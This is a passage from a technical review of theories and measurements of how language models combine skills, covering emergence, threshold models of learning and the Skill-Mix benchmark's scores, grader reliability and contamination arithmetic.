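The counting argument applies to safety tests as well as to training data. With 10,000 skills there are about 2.5 × 10^27 possible groups of eight, and no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Testers can estimate the average success rate from a random sample. But the theory doesn't identify which combinations a model can handle, so testers can't use it to determine whether a particular dangerous combination is one of them.

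## Is the gain sudden? Models that add a learning process

The original theory contains no sudden gain. In the earlier example of a model that grows tenfold three times, the limit on the error rate for 80 percent of groups of four fell steadily, from 98 percent to 56, then 31, then 16.5. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, note that emergence in this sense has no phase transition, which is an abrupt change at a critical value, such as water freezing at 0 °C. The largest size of combination whose error rate stays under a chosen target grows slowly.

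The theory doesn't explain jumps like GPT-3's in three-digit addition. Such a jump might come from how the task is scored, or from the task requiring many things to go right together. It might also come from the learning process, which Arora and Goyal left out and later models include.

### How a smooth gain can look abrupt

Suppose a tester calls a model competent at groups of four once the limit above is 31 percent or less. The first two models fail and the third passes. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the limit fell at every step.

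Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo raised this kind of objection in 2023 against much of the published evidence for emergence. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, describe how the three rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens of an answer are wrong. Under that score the improvement looked smooth. ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of slides about their paper, sets out the algebra. As with Sinha and colleagues' multi-step tasks, the chance of getting all L tokens right is p^L if each is independently right with probability p, but the average number of wrong tokens is only L(1 − p). For an answer of five tokens:

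| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Wrong tokens on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 0.1 |

Small tests make the gain look more sudden. A model with 1 percent accuracy scores zero on a 100-question test more than a third of the time, so its early progress is easy to miss.

The same arithmetic applies to skills. If a passage needs eight skills and each independently works 80 percent of the time, all eight work only 17 percent of the time (0.8^8). At 95 percent each, the figure is 66 percent. Measured on whole passages, the model goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, even though each skill's success rate rose by less than a fifth. Arora and Goyal's theory doesn't include this effect, because it starts from mistakes on whole passages.

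The product also assumes one try per skill. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, study models that reason step by step and can repeat a failed step. In their simplest case, a task needs m skills in order, and the model succeeds if at least m of its allowed steps work. If a task needs eight skills and each step works 80 percent of the time, a model allowed eight steps succeeds 17 percent of the time, the same as the product. With twelve steps, the same model succeeds 93 percent of the time. This gain depends on the assumption that a failed step never undoes earlier progress.

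Schaeffer and colleagues' argument has held up only in part. Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic, since a model that adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They add that Wei and colleagues had already found a few tasks, such as modular arithmetic, where scores jumped even with partial credit. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tested the argument on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. They replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the right option, and with a squared-error score. Accuracy and both replacements stayed flat until the training loss dropped below a certain value, then improved. In support of Schaeffer and colleagues, Berti and colleagues describe a study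 by Sun and Wang that pooled results from thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reads the original objection narrowly: a smoother score makes the improvement easier to forecast, but nobody has to prefer that score. This seems right, because the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters when, for example, a bridge design needs every figure to be correct. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues also allowed that some real discontinuities could exist.

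Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suggest how both sides could be partly right. They trained many copies of each model from different random starting values. For the synthetic tasks, which included counting, Berti and colleagues report that there were 200 to 250 copies at each size. Near the size where an ability appears, the copies fell into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed, with few in between. A copy's chance of succeeding rose smoothly with size. Developers of large models train one copy per size, so they may see a jump or a gentle slope depending on luck. The two groups remained visible under continuous scores, so the scoring didn't create them. Baherwani and colleagues' Pythia copies, some of which never learned to continue a repeated string, fit this pattern.

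### Learning from passages with one unknown skill

A sudden transition appears once the skill graph includes a learner. Kuo-Yu Liao, Cheng-Shang Chang and Y.-W. Peter Hong study one in *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*. Their learner can acquire a skill from a passage only if it already knows every other skill in the passage. It goes through the training passages repeatedly until it can learn nothing more.

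Suppose a learner has four passages. One needs only irony, another needs irony and division, a third needs division and pronouns, and the last needs chess and tax law. In the first round the learner picks up irony. Division is then the only unknown skill in the second passage, so the learner picks that up too, which makes pronouns learnable from the third. It never learns chess or tax law, because the only passage that needs either skill needs both.

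Engineers use this procedure to decode low-density parity-check codes, a type of error-correcting code, so Liao and colleagues could borrow an existing analysis. Each check in such a code is a rule that ties several bits together, and a receiver that has lost just one of those bits can work it out from the rest. Recovering that bit may leave another check with only one missing bit, which the receiver can then recover too.

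Let R be the number of training passages divided by the number of skills, and let c be the average number of skills a passage needs. The number for each passage follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent rare events. The skills are chosen at random, so each occurs in cR passages on average. Let q be the share of skills still unlearned when the learner can make no further progress.

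Now pick a skill and one passage that needs it. The number of *other* unknown skills in that passage has mean cq, so the chance that there are none is e^(−cq). The passage is useless for learning this skill with probability

p = 1 − e^(−cq).

The skill occurs in cR passages on average, so an average of cR(1 − p) of them are useful. It stays unknown if none are, which has probability

q = e^(−cR(1 − p)).

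Putting the second formula into the first gives

p = 1 − exp(−c·exp(−cR(1 − p))).

The test error is also p. The learner understands a fresh passage if it knows every skill in it, and the chance of that is again e^(−cq), or 1 − p.

With c = 5, the solution depends strongly on R. The table shows the share of fresh passages the learner understands after a given number of rounds.

| Round | R = 2 | R = 3 |
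|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| 7 | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 1.2% | 35% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 98% |
| 11 | 1.2% | over 99.99% |

At R = 2 the learner stops improving at an error of 0.988, knowing 11 percent of the skills. More than half of the passages it "understands" need no skills at all, which the Poisson distribution allows. At R = 3 it learns slowly for seven rounds and then learns almost everything in the next four. The final error is about one in 650,000.

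Liao and colleagues place the thresholds at an R of about 1 for c = 3, 1.5 for c = 4 and 2.5 for c = 5. Solving the equation more precisely gives 1.04, 1.47 and 2.46. In this equation, the error jumps only if c is greater than e (about 2.72). With fewer skills per passage, enough passages have a single unknown skill from the start, so the error declines gradually. At c = 3 the jump is still modest, with the error falling from about 80 percent to about 26 percent.

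A learner that can cope with two unknown skills in a passage needs much less text, with reported thresholds of about 0.5 for c = 4 and 0.6 for c = 5. By the same equations, however, the threshold for c = 5 is closer to 0.53, and at c = 4 the error falls steeply but without a jump. The threshold therefore depends on how capable the learner is, and nobody knows which learning rule, if any, describes a neural network.

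The threshold depends even more on c. For the one-skill learner, it is about 18 passages per skill at c = 8 and about 460,000 at c = 20. A corpus of 20 billion passages and 10,000 skills has two million passages per skill, so this learner would be far past its threshold unless passages needed more than about 21 skills each. The theory therefore predicts a jump but not where it occurs, and for many plausible values of c, the jump would have happened with a tiny fraction of the text that developers now use.

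Knowing skills separately may not be enough to use them together, so Liao and colleagues also draw a graph of associations, which joins two learned skills if they occur in the same training passage. They calculate when most of the learned skills form one connected cluster, called a giant component. With c = 1, single skills are easy to learn but rarely appear together, and a giant component forms only once R passes about 1.5. With c = 5, nearly all the skills learned at R = 2 already belong to one cluster, but they make up only 11 percent of the list. Once R passes the threshold of 2.5, the cluster includes almost every skill, so the learner gains skills and associations at the same time. The calculation assumes that skills are learned independently, and it matched simulated graphs well except at low c.

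Prerequisites add a second threshold. In one version of the model, the learner studies general text and then specialised text, and it can learn a specialised skill only after learning the basic skills that skill requires. With an average of three basic skills per general passage, three specialised skills per specialised passage and three prerequisites per specialised skill, the learner fails most specialised passages until R exceeds about 1 for both kinds of text.

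### Sudden skills under a smooth loss

In Liao and colleagues' model, the test error itself jumps. If language models learned this way, their loss would drop abruptly at some point, but the measured scaling laws are smooth. Arora and Goyal start from the smooth loss and get no jump.

Both can hold only if different skills reach their thresholds at different times. Dividing skills into subjects isn't enough to ensure this. Liao and colleagues analysed several classes of skills that share passages and found that the classes cross the threshold together, because progress in one class makes the shared passages easier for the others.

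A more promising approach is to assume that some skills are much more common than others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a model in which a network learns skills one at a time, the most common first, and the loss is the total frequency of the skills it hasn't learned. If the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1 + a), for some positive a, then the loss after K skills is roughly proportional to 1/K^a, a power law like the measured one. With a = 1, learning the hundredth skill lowers the remaining loss by about 1 percent, which is too little to notice on a chart even if the network goes from failing at that skill to mastering it suddenly.

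*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) tested this on 64 small tasks, some of which came up far more often than others. In each task, a network had to determine whether two particular bits in a string differed. The loss on each task dropped suddenly, usually earlier for the more common tasks, but the weighted average over all 64 fell smoothly, with a decline 22.6 times as wide as that of a typical task.

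Each of these tasks needed only one skill, so the experiment left out the mixing that causes Liao and colleagues' jump. In a second experiment, each of 32 tasks combined a private skill with a shared one. The loss on one such task fell in two steps, first when the network learned the private skill and again when it learned the shared one. So staggered learning can still occur with some mixing. It is an open question whether it also occurs when passages need eight skills from a common pool, and Minniti and colleagues say they haven't tested their framework on natural language.

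### Concepts beneath skills

In Liao and colleagues' model, only the amount of text matters, not the size of the learner, so the model can't show an ability that large networks have and small ones lack. Nayak and Varshney criticize this and add a layer to fix it. In their version, a language model learns *concepts* from texts, by the same one-unknown-at-a-time procedure, and builds skills out of concepts. The number of concepts it can learn is proportional to its number of parameters.

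This lets them derive a rule that Arora and Goyal took from measurements by Hoffmann and colleagues, that parameters and training data should grow in the same proportion to make the best use of a computing budget. Because training computation grows with parameters times tokens, a model with twice as many concepts to learn can be trained on only half as much text on a fixed budget.

To spend a growing budget optimally, a developer must keep the ratio of texts to concepts constant, and both must grow with the square root of the budget. If text grew more slowly than concepts, the number of texts per concept would eventually drop below the threshold, the procedure would stall, and the share of concepts learned would shrink to nothing. If text grew faster, the model would soon learn practically every concept within its reach, and the developer could do better by moving some of the budget from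 text to model size.

The best ratio of texts to concepts is close to the threshold. In the paper's numerical example, a concept takes 200,000 parameters and a text needs six concepts. Chinchilla then has 350,000 concepts and 1.75 million texts, or five texts per concept. The threshold for six concepts per text is about 4.5. But the match to Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter comes from the choice of constants. One of them makes each text 800,000 tokens long, about the length of a very long novel, and it is hard to see why a reader would need only six concepts to understand it. The conclusion about equal growth doesn't depend on these numbers.

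Skills come in levels. To acquire a skill, a model needs at least one of the skill's concepts and all of its prerequisites from the level below. Two skills at the same level are linked if the training texts bring enough pairs of their concepts together and the model already has the prerequisites of both. Nayak and Varshney assume that a model can combine any two skills connected by a chain of links.

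They then use a classic result about random graphs. If the average number of links per skill, d, is below 1, the graph consists of small fragments. If d is above 1, a giant component appears, and the share g of skills in it satisfies g = 1 − exp(−dg). A language model succeeds at a task that needs m skills whenever all m are in the giant component, so its accuracy on such tasks is at least g^m.

| Average links per skill | Skills in the giant component | Guaranteed accuracy on a four-skill task |
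|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | almost none | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 12% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 94% | 78% |

The giant component grows continuously from zero, so this transition is a sharp bend, unlike the gap in Liao and colleagues' test error. The power m then makes accuracy rise more steeply, as it does for independent skills.

Higher levels connect later because their links require prerequisites that are already well connected. A task that draws on a single level therefore shows one abrupt rise in accuracy as the model grows. If the task's skills are spread over many neighbouring levels, the rises merge into a smooth curve. If they cluster at widely separated levels, accuracy rises, stalls and rises again. Nayak and Varshney illustrate this with 100 levels of 1,000 skills each and a task whose skills centre on levels 20, 60 and 95. They suggest that a plateau in a model's performance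 may signal another rise.

That is an interesting possibility but a weak prediction. Nobody can observe the levels, and the model can produce a step, a slope or a staircase depending on how one chooses to spread a task's skills over them. A plateau could equally mean that the task has no harder skills left to master, or that some of its questions have wrong answer keys.

### If A goes with B, and B with C

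In this account, most of the skill pairs that a model can combine come from the chain rule. Nayak and Varshney assume that if the training data contain enough texts that combine skills A and B, and enough that combine B and C, the model can combine A and C. With 1,000 skills averaging two links each, about 1,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs are linked, or 0.2 percent. But the giant component contains 80 percent of the skills, so the assumption makes about 63 percent of all pairs combinable. For every pair that the texts support directly, the model can combine roughly 300 others by inference, often through chains of around ten links.

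The ability to combine things isn't generally transitive. A model may have read many limericks about dogs and many veterinary reports about dogs, and still be unable to write a decent veterinary report as a limerick. The small networks that Chang and colleagues trained are another reason for caution, because they answered at chance whenever the training data didn't show that one input could replace another. Even if each step independently worked 90 percent of the time, a chain of ten steps would work only about 35 percent.

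The closest experimental test is by Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. They trained a small language model on an artificial language with 900 entities, such as "man" or "telephone", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall". They divided both into ten classes and let an entity take properties only from its own class. The training data contained a small part of the permitted pairs. The model could judge an unseen pair from the properties that entities share. If "man" and "lawyer" have some properties in common, "lawyer" can probably take others that go with "man".

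Random-graph theory predicts when such chains join up. The number of distinct pairs needed grows with the square root of the product of the number of entities and the number of properties, so four times as many properties should double the training required. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, the amount of training before the model began to get better at matching entities with properties changed as predicted. Its accuracy reached 30 to 35 percent, whereas memorising the pairs it had seen could have given at most about 20 percent.

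So a network can infer unseen pairs through links, and a threshold can predict when it starts to do so. On a different task, putting scrambled sentences back in order, the transition also shifted regularly, but with the 1.5 power of the number of properties, so four times as many properties means eight times as much training. Lubana and colleagues don't explain this. The test is also easier for the chain rule to pass than real language would be, because the classes are designed so that whatever suits one member suits the others, which makes the inference valid. The test also concerns which words go together, and writing a veterinary limerick takes more than knowing that "veterinary" and "limerick" may share a sentence.

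Nayak and Varshney have since changed the part of their model that counts joint appearances in text. With Ellis-Mohr, they found that the original version failed to reproduce the basic fact that training results get worse as developers move away from the best ratio of data to parameters. In some cases it even predicted better accuracy away from that ratio. In the 2025 version, a language model acquires a skill once it has learned enough of the concepts connected to it, and skills no longer have to occur together in the training data. They report that the revised model still produces sudden gains and plateaus. But the original reason to expect that a language model could combine skills A and C was that some texts join A with B and others join B with C, and the revised rule for acquiring skills no longer depends on such texts.

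## Skill-Mix: asking models to combine random skills

The models of learning differ on how a language model might come to combine skills A and C, but one can also test the language model by asking it to combine them. In an appendix to their original theory paper, Arora and Goyal included a few texts that chatbots wrote in response to such requests. Later in 2023, they and four colleagues turned the idea into a test that uses random combinations of skills, which they describe in *Skill-Mix*.

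### How the test works

Skill-Mix uses a list of 101 language skills and 100 topics. For each question, a program picks k skills and one topic at random, and the tester asks a model to write a short text on the topic that shows all k skills. In this section, k is the number of skills requested, not the number that a passage needs in the theory.

The skills in Skill-Mix come from Wikipedia and from textbooks on subjects such as logic, rhetoric and theory of mind. Examples are metaphor and *modus ponens*, an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". Every skill has a Wikipedia entry or listing, so each should appear in a model's training data. The developers dropped skills that turn up by accident in ordinary English, skills that combine badly with others (such as situational irony) and skills that even people find hard to spot. They chose topics that are fairly rare in print, such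 as beekeeping and the Ottoman Empire, so that a model was less likely to have seen the same skills shown on the same topic.

In one question, GPT-4 had to write about duelling in at most three sentences, using four skills: metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and *statistical syllogism* (arguing from what is mostly true to a particular case). It wrote as a boastful duellist who calls the duel a "dance with steel" and compares the certainty of victory to that of an object falling to the ground. The duellist claims to be nimble because most duellists of such renown are, and says that only uneven ground could explain a defeat. The text uses all four skills but is one sentence too long. GPT-4 corrected this when asked to check its answer.

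The limit is always k − 1 sentences, so at least one sentence has to show more than one skill. A text can earn k + 3 points: one for each skill, one for staying on the topic, one for making sense and one for keeping to the limit. The model receives a definition and an example of each skill, writes an answer and then gets a chance to improve it.

Another language model grades the texts. GPT-4 graded 100 combinations at each k, and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta, graded 30. The model being tested writes three texts for each combination. The grader marks each text three times, and a majority vote decides each point. Only the best of the three texts counts, and the main score is the share of combinations for which that text earns full marks.

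Keeping the best of three texts for each combination raises the scores. If a model gets full marks on 24 percent of combinations, the success rate of a single text could be anywhere from 8 percent, if only one of the three texts succeeds on each of those combinations, to 24 percent, if all three do.

The test isn't easy for people either. The developers each tried six questions with k = 4 and took more than seven minutes per question on average.

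### The scores from 2023

Models sometimes named a skill in the text instead of showing it, for example by calling a remark "a red herring". Skill-Mix therefore also reports stricter scores, which give no point for a skill that the text names. The table shows the share of combinations that earned full marks under the stricter rule, with GPT-4 as the grader. All the models in it are long out of date.

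| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 13% | 1% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 25% | 1% | 0% | – | – |
| Xwin-LM-70B | 36% | 11% | 2% | 1% | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 43% | 10% | 1% | 0% | – |
| GPT-4 | 91% | 63% | 45% | 24% | 19% |

GPT-4 was far ahead, and most of the other models scored close to zero by k = 3. Part of this drop comes from all-or-nothing scoring, as with GPT-3's arithmetic. Skill-Mix also reports a *skill fraction*, the average share of the requested skills that a text shows, counting zero if the text misses any of the other three points. For LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, the skill fraction falls from 61 percent at k = 2 to 43 percent at k = 3 and 40 percent at k = 4, while the full-mark rate falls from 25 percent to zero. GPT-4's skill fraction at k = 5 is 82 percent. When its best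 attempt fell short of full marks, it still showed nearly four of the five skills on average.

Several models did much worse on Skill-Mix than their reputations suggested. One was Xwin-LM-70B, which had just overtaken GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a popular automatic comparison of chatbots. Falcon-180B-Chat scored lower than LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, though it ranked higher on a well-known leaderboard of open models. Skill-Mix's developers suspect that companies had trained these models on material resembling the leaderboard tests, at the expense of general ability, which they call "cramming for the leaderboard".

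The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. It went through at least eight versions. The final one improved GPT-4's answers but made those of the LLaMA-2 models slightly worse above k = 2, so the LLaMA-2 models were given the previous version in those cases. Falcon sometimes put its text in the wrong part of the reply, which could leave the grader with nothing to mark. A low score can therefore reflect trouble following instructions as well as trouble combining skills.

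### How far can we trust the graders?

The two graders gave very different scores. Under the looser rule, which allows a text to name its skills, GPT-4 gave LLaMA-2-70B-Chat full marks on 28 percent of combinations at k = 2 and 2 percent at k = 3. When LLaMA-2-70B-Chat graded its own texts, the figures were 90 and 47 percent. It also favored the smaller LLaMA-2 models. GPT-4 rated Mistral-7B about the same as LLaMA-2-7B-Chat or slightly higher, but LLaMA-2-70B-Chat rated LLaMA-2-7B-Chat well above Mistral-7B at k = 3 and k = 4.

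The developers found a similar but smaller family bias among the GPT models. After checking samples by hand, they judged GPT-4 the more accurate grader, so most discussions of Skill-Mix use its marks. But GPT-4 was also the top-scoring model, and it graded its own answers. The developers argue that marking an answer is easier than writing one, and report that, for a given k, GPT-4 seemed better at marking than at answering. They say the relationship between the two abilities needs more study.

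Zhao and colleagues later had Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from a different company, mark texts by LLaMA-2-13B-Chat before and after further training. Claude gave higher marks than GPT-4. At k = 3, it gave full marks to 57 percent of combinations from the further-trained model, compared with 33 percent for GPT-4. Nearly all the combinations that got full marks from GPT-4 also got them from Claude, and both graders' marks rose greatly after the training. Comparisons between models therefore seem more reliable than the percentages themselves.

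Five language-technology researchers marked five of GPT-4's texts with k = 4, which made 35 separate points. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of their marks for a point averaged 0.26. GPT-4's marks differed from the human average by 0.26 as well, and LLaMA-2's by 0.27. The models were therefore roughly as close to the human average as the researchers were to each other. This is some reassurance about using models as markers, but the researchers' disagreement leaves doubt about how reliable the marking is.

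Full marks at k = 5 require eight points, so small disagreements between graders add up. If two graders independently agreed on each point 90 percent of the time, they would agree on all eight only 43 percent of the time. The human graders were also stricter about whether a text made sense, a point that the machine graders gave in more than 90 percent of cases. The full-mark rates would probably have been lower with human graders.

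### Does Skill-Mix confirm the doubling rule?

In their slides, Chen and Arora write that Skill-Mix "verified" the doubling rule. They say models of around 10 billion parameters can handle one or two skills at once, models of around 100 billion can handle three, and GPT-4 can handle five. Zhao and colleagues also say that the test validated the theory's prediction of gradual improvement with scale.

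The evidence for doubling is thin and comes mainly from the three LLaMA-2 models, which share their training data and methods. *Skill-Mix* defines a model's *saturation point* as the k at which its score drops off. It reports a saturation point of 2 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3 for both the 13-billion and 70-billion ones. With the LLaMA-2 grader, saturation points are usually one or two skills higher.

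The largest of these models has ten times as many parameters as the smallest, but all three trained on the same 2 trillion tokens. By the scaling law as Arora and Goyal write it, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters on that much text lowers the excess entropy from 0.33 to 0.23. The theory then predicts combinations about 1.4 times as large, rather than twice as large. A rise in the saturation point from 2 to 3 fits this quite well, but the match is weak evidence, because the saturation points are whole numbers read off a steep decline and the largest model did no better than the middle one at k = 3. Each got full marks on 1 percent of combinations under the stricter rule, and under the looser rule the middle model was ahead, by 5 percent to 2. GPT-4 can't be used to measure the rate because OpenAI has not published its size or the amount of text it trained on.

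Skill-Mix also measures writing, whereas the theory covers comprehension, and it tests chatbots that were further trained to follow instructions. That training varies between companies and can change the scores considerably without making a model larger, as it did for the small models that Zhao and colleagues trained.

The combinations also differ from those behind the doubling rule, which concerns glued competence. In Skill-Mix, all the skills must appear in a few sentences, which is closer to one-passage competence. The theory's average for one-passage competence is the same for pairs as for groups of five. The steep fall in Skill-Mix scores doesn't contradict this, because a passage that tests a pair in the theory also needs several other skills, whereas a Skill-Mix text with k = 2 needs to show only two. This difference also means that the theory doesn't predict how fast the scores should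 fall.

### Harder than separate skills

Skill-Mix provides evidence on whether combining skills is harder than using each one separately, which the doubling rule doesn't address. If every skill in a text succeeded or failed independently, with the same probability whatever else the text had to do, GPT-4's 91 percent at k = 2 would imply a success rate of about 95 percent per skill. Five skills would then all succeed 79 percent of the time (0.91^2.5), but the actual figure is 24 percent.

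The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because 91 percent is a best-of-three score. If the three attempts are independent, a single text with two skills succeeds 55 percent of the time. A single text with five skills would then succeed 23 percent of the time, and the best of three would succeed 54 percent of the time, still more than double GPT-4's score.

The skill fraction falls from 95 percent at k = 2 to 82 percent at k = 5, so GPT-4 used each skill less reliably when it had to combine more of them. Five independent skills at 82 percent would all succeed 37 percent of the time, which is much closer to 24 percent. Fitting five skills into one coherent situation seems to be hard in itself, as the developers found when they tried it. Lack of space is not an obvious explanation, since the length limit allows more room per skill at k = 5 (four-fifths of a sentence) than at k = 2 (half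 a sentence).

### Removing the common skills

The theory's guarantees apply to common skills first, so the developers expected the test to be harder without those skills. They used GPT-4 to look for skills in three-sentence passages from RedPajama, a public collection of training text with 1.2 trillion tokens. Seventeen of the 101 skills appeared in at least 5 percent of passages, and the developers rescored the models with those 17 excluded.

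GPT-3.5-turbo's score dropped from 10 to 4 percent at k = 3, and Xwin-LM-70B's from 11 to 6 percent. GPT-4's scores rose slightly at k = 2, 3 and 4, but fell from 24 to 12 percent at k = 5 and from 19 to 8 percent at k = 6.

These last figures are based on very few texts. The filter in the official *Skill-Mix* code discards any combination that contains one of the seventeen unwanted skills. With five skills per combination, about 39 combinations in 100 remain, and with six, about 32. GPT-4's 12 percent therefore represents about five successes, and its 8 percent about three. With so few successes, the true rate at k = 5 could easily be anywhere from 5 to 25 percent.

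If the filter worked this way, GPT-4 succeeded on about a third of the five-skill combinations that included a common skill and on an eighth of those that didn't. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but there is a simpler explanation. A writer can show a skill without trying if it occurs in at least one passage in twenty, so a combination of k skills that includes such a skill is almost as easy as a combination of k − 1 skills.

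### Had GPT-4 seen these combinations before?

The claim that GPT-4 went beyond a "stochastic parrot" is based on a calculation in *Skill-Mix*. The calculation uses measured frequencies of real skills, unlike the theory's count of combinations.

After removing the seventeen common skills, the developers estimated three quantities:

- A given skill appears in at most 1.44 percent of three-sentence passages, averaged over the skills.
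- A given topic appears in at most 0.22 percent, averaged over the topics.
- RedPajama has at most 50 billion sentences, each of which can begin a passage.

If skills and topics occur independently, a particular combination of k skills and one topic should appear

0.0144^k × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000

times in the collection. For k = 5 this is 0.07, so at most 7 percent of the combinations can have appeared there. GPT-4 got full marks on 12 percent. Even if it succeeded on every combination that it had seen, the other 5 percent must have been new, which is about two-fifths of its successes. The developers set the bar at one-third, and GPT-4 clears it. For k = 6 the formula gives 0.001 against a score of 8 percent, so practically all the successes must have been new.

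RedPajama is only a stand-in for GPT-4's training data, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. The expected count grows in proportion to the size of the collection. Zhao and colleagues redid the calculation for 2 trillion tokens, the amount used for LLaMA-2, and got 11 percent for k = 5, just below GPT-4's 12 percent, but they add that GPT-4 may have trained on more. In a December 2023 talk, Arora said that the calculation assumed training data of "about 10 trillion". If he meant tokens, the argument fails at k = 5. The table extends the formula to all three sizes.

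| Skills (k) | Expected appearances, 1.2 trillion tokens | 2 trillion | 10 trillion | GPT-4's full-mark rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 39 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 8% |

At k = 4, the typical combination would already have appeared several times in RedPajama. At k = 5, the margin would disappear if the corpus had slightly over 2 trillion tokens. It is also smaller than the uncertainty in GPT-4's score, since five successes in about forty are compatible with a true rate below 7 percent. At k = 6, the margin is large enough to remain with a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and after allowing for the small number of combinations tested.

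Passage length is another weak point. The frequencies come from three-sentence passages, but an answer may have four sentences at k = 5 and five at k = 6, and longer passages can contain more skills. If every frequency rises in proportion to length, the expected count for RedPajama grows to 0.38 at k = 5 and 0.035 at k = 6. The result for k = 6 also holds under this change, but not if the corpus also has 10 trillion tokens.

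The assumption of independence matters even more. The developers checked it for pairs of skills but not for larger groups, because that would have taken too much computation. A group of six contains fifteen pairs, so small departures from independence can compound. If each pair occurred together a third more often than chance would allow, and these effects multiplied, groups of six would occur about 75 times as often as the formula predicts. That would use up nearly the whole margin at k = 6. An excess of this size is plausible for skills that tend to occur in the same kinds of writing, such as several fallacies in one political speech.

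These calculations are deliberately unfavourable to GPT-4, because they assume that no combination appears twice in the corpus and that GPT-4 succeeded on every combination it had seen. If it did equally well on seen and unseen combinations, at least 93 percent of its successes at k = 5 would be absent from RedPajama, and over half would be absent from a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. GPT-4 therefore very likely wrote some combinations that were absent from its training data. The calculation comes close to proving this only for k = 6, and only if skills are nearly independent.

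"New" here means only that GPT-4 had not seen five or six particular skills together in a few sentences on the chosen topic. By the same formula, each pair of skills would have appeared with that topic about 23,000 times in RedPajama. For example, GPT-4 had probably seen many metaphors about duelling that also showed self-serving bias.

### Later uses

The developers hoped for a family of such tests, with separate research groups keeping secret lists of skills for subjects such as law, economics and coding. They published only 10 skills and 10 topics, to keep companies from training for the test. They also set up a leaderboard that scores models on the full lists. To enter a model, its owner has to provide access to its weights and pay for the grading.

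There seem to be no published scores on the full lists for any leading model of 2025 or 2026. The 2023 results are therefore no guide to how many skills current models can combine. Later researchers have mostly run reduced versions on smaller models:

- *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization* (2024) used k from 1 to 4 to test DBRX, a 132-billion-parameter model that activates only some of its parts for each token. Standard errors as large as 0.245 on a scale from 0 to 1 suggest that the samples were tiny.
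- *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) kept only the literary and rhetorical skills, because these overlap least, and asked for a single sentence with one or two of them.
- Berthon and colleagues used two of the public skills, modus ponens and statistical syllogism, to find out whether a 3-billion-parameter model could combine skills that it had learned separately.

The conference version of *Skill-Mix* reports that results on the ten public skills are very close to those on the full list. This is true for small k, but at k = 5 GPT-4 got full marks on only 13 percent of combinations of the public skills, compared with 36 percent on the full list under the looser rule. The scores look like multiples of one-fifteenth, so this difference, too, may be mostly chance.

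*Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026, with Arora as a co-author) introduces Skill²-Bench, the nearest thing to a version of Skill-Mix for other subjects. It covers 558 skills in nine areas, including mathematics, coding, planning and creative writing. Each task is a chain of 2 to 10 questions that need different skills, rather than one text that shows several skills at once. Each question depends on the answer to the one before, so a chain might start with a calculation and then use the result to plan a schedule. A program can check the answers in most of the areas, which avoids much of the trouble with graders.

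The team asked each model the same kinds of question in two settings, once with a single skill throughout and once inside a mixed chain. These are the average accuracies over five areas with checkable answers:

| Model | Single skill | Mixed chain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.9% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.4% | 15.8% |

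The scores are averages over single steps, so a long chain doesn't lower them just by offering more chances to fail. If mixing skills had no effect on individual steps, the two columns would be equal. The gap between them therefore shows how much mixing skills lowers the scores on individual steps, an effect the doubling rule can't separate from the added chances to fail. The gap was about five points for the three strongest models in the table and at least twice that for the two weakest.

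Some of the loss may come from wrong answers carried forward from earlier steps. But He and colleagues also found that models tended to keep using the previous step's skill when the next step needed a different one. They scored each change of skill by how much it lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, and most models did worse on tasks with harder changes. Claude's score fell from 72.2 percent on the easiest third of tasks to 68.6 percent on the hardest third, while GPT-5.4 mini showed no overall decline. In 2026 the strongest models tested still did worse when they had to switch between skills, but the drop was much smaller than GPT-4's when it had to combine five skills in four sentences.

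## Training on some combinations and testing on others

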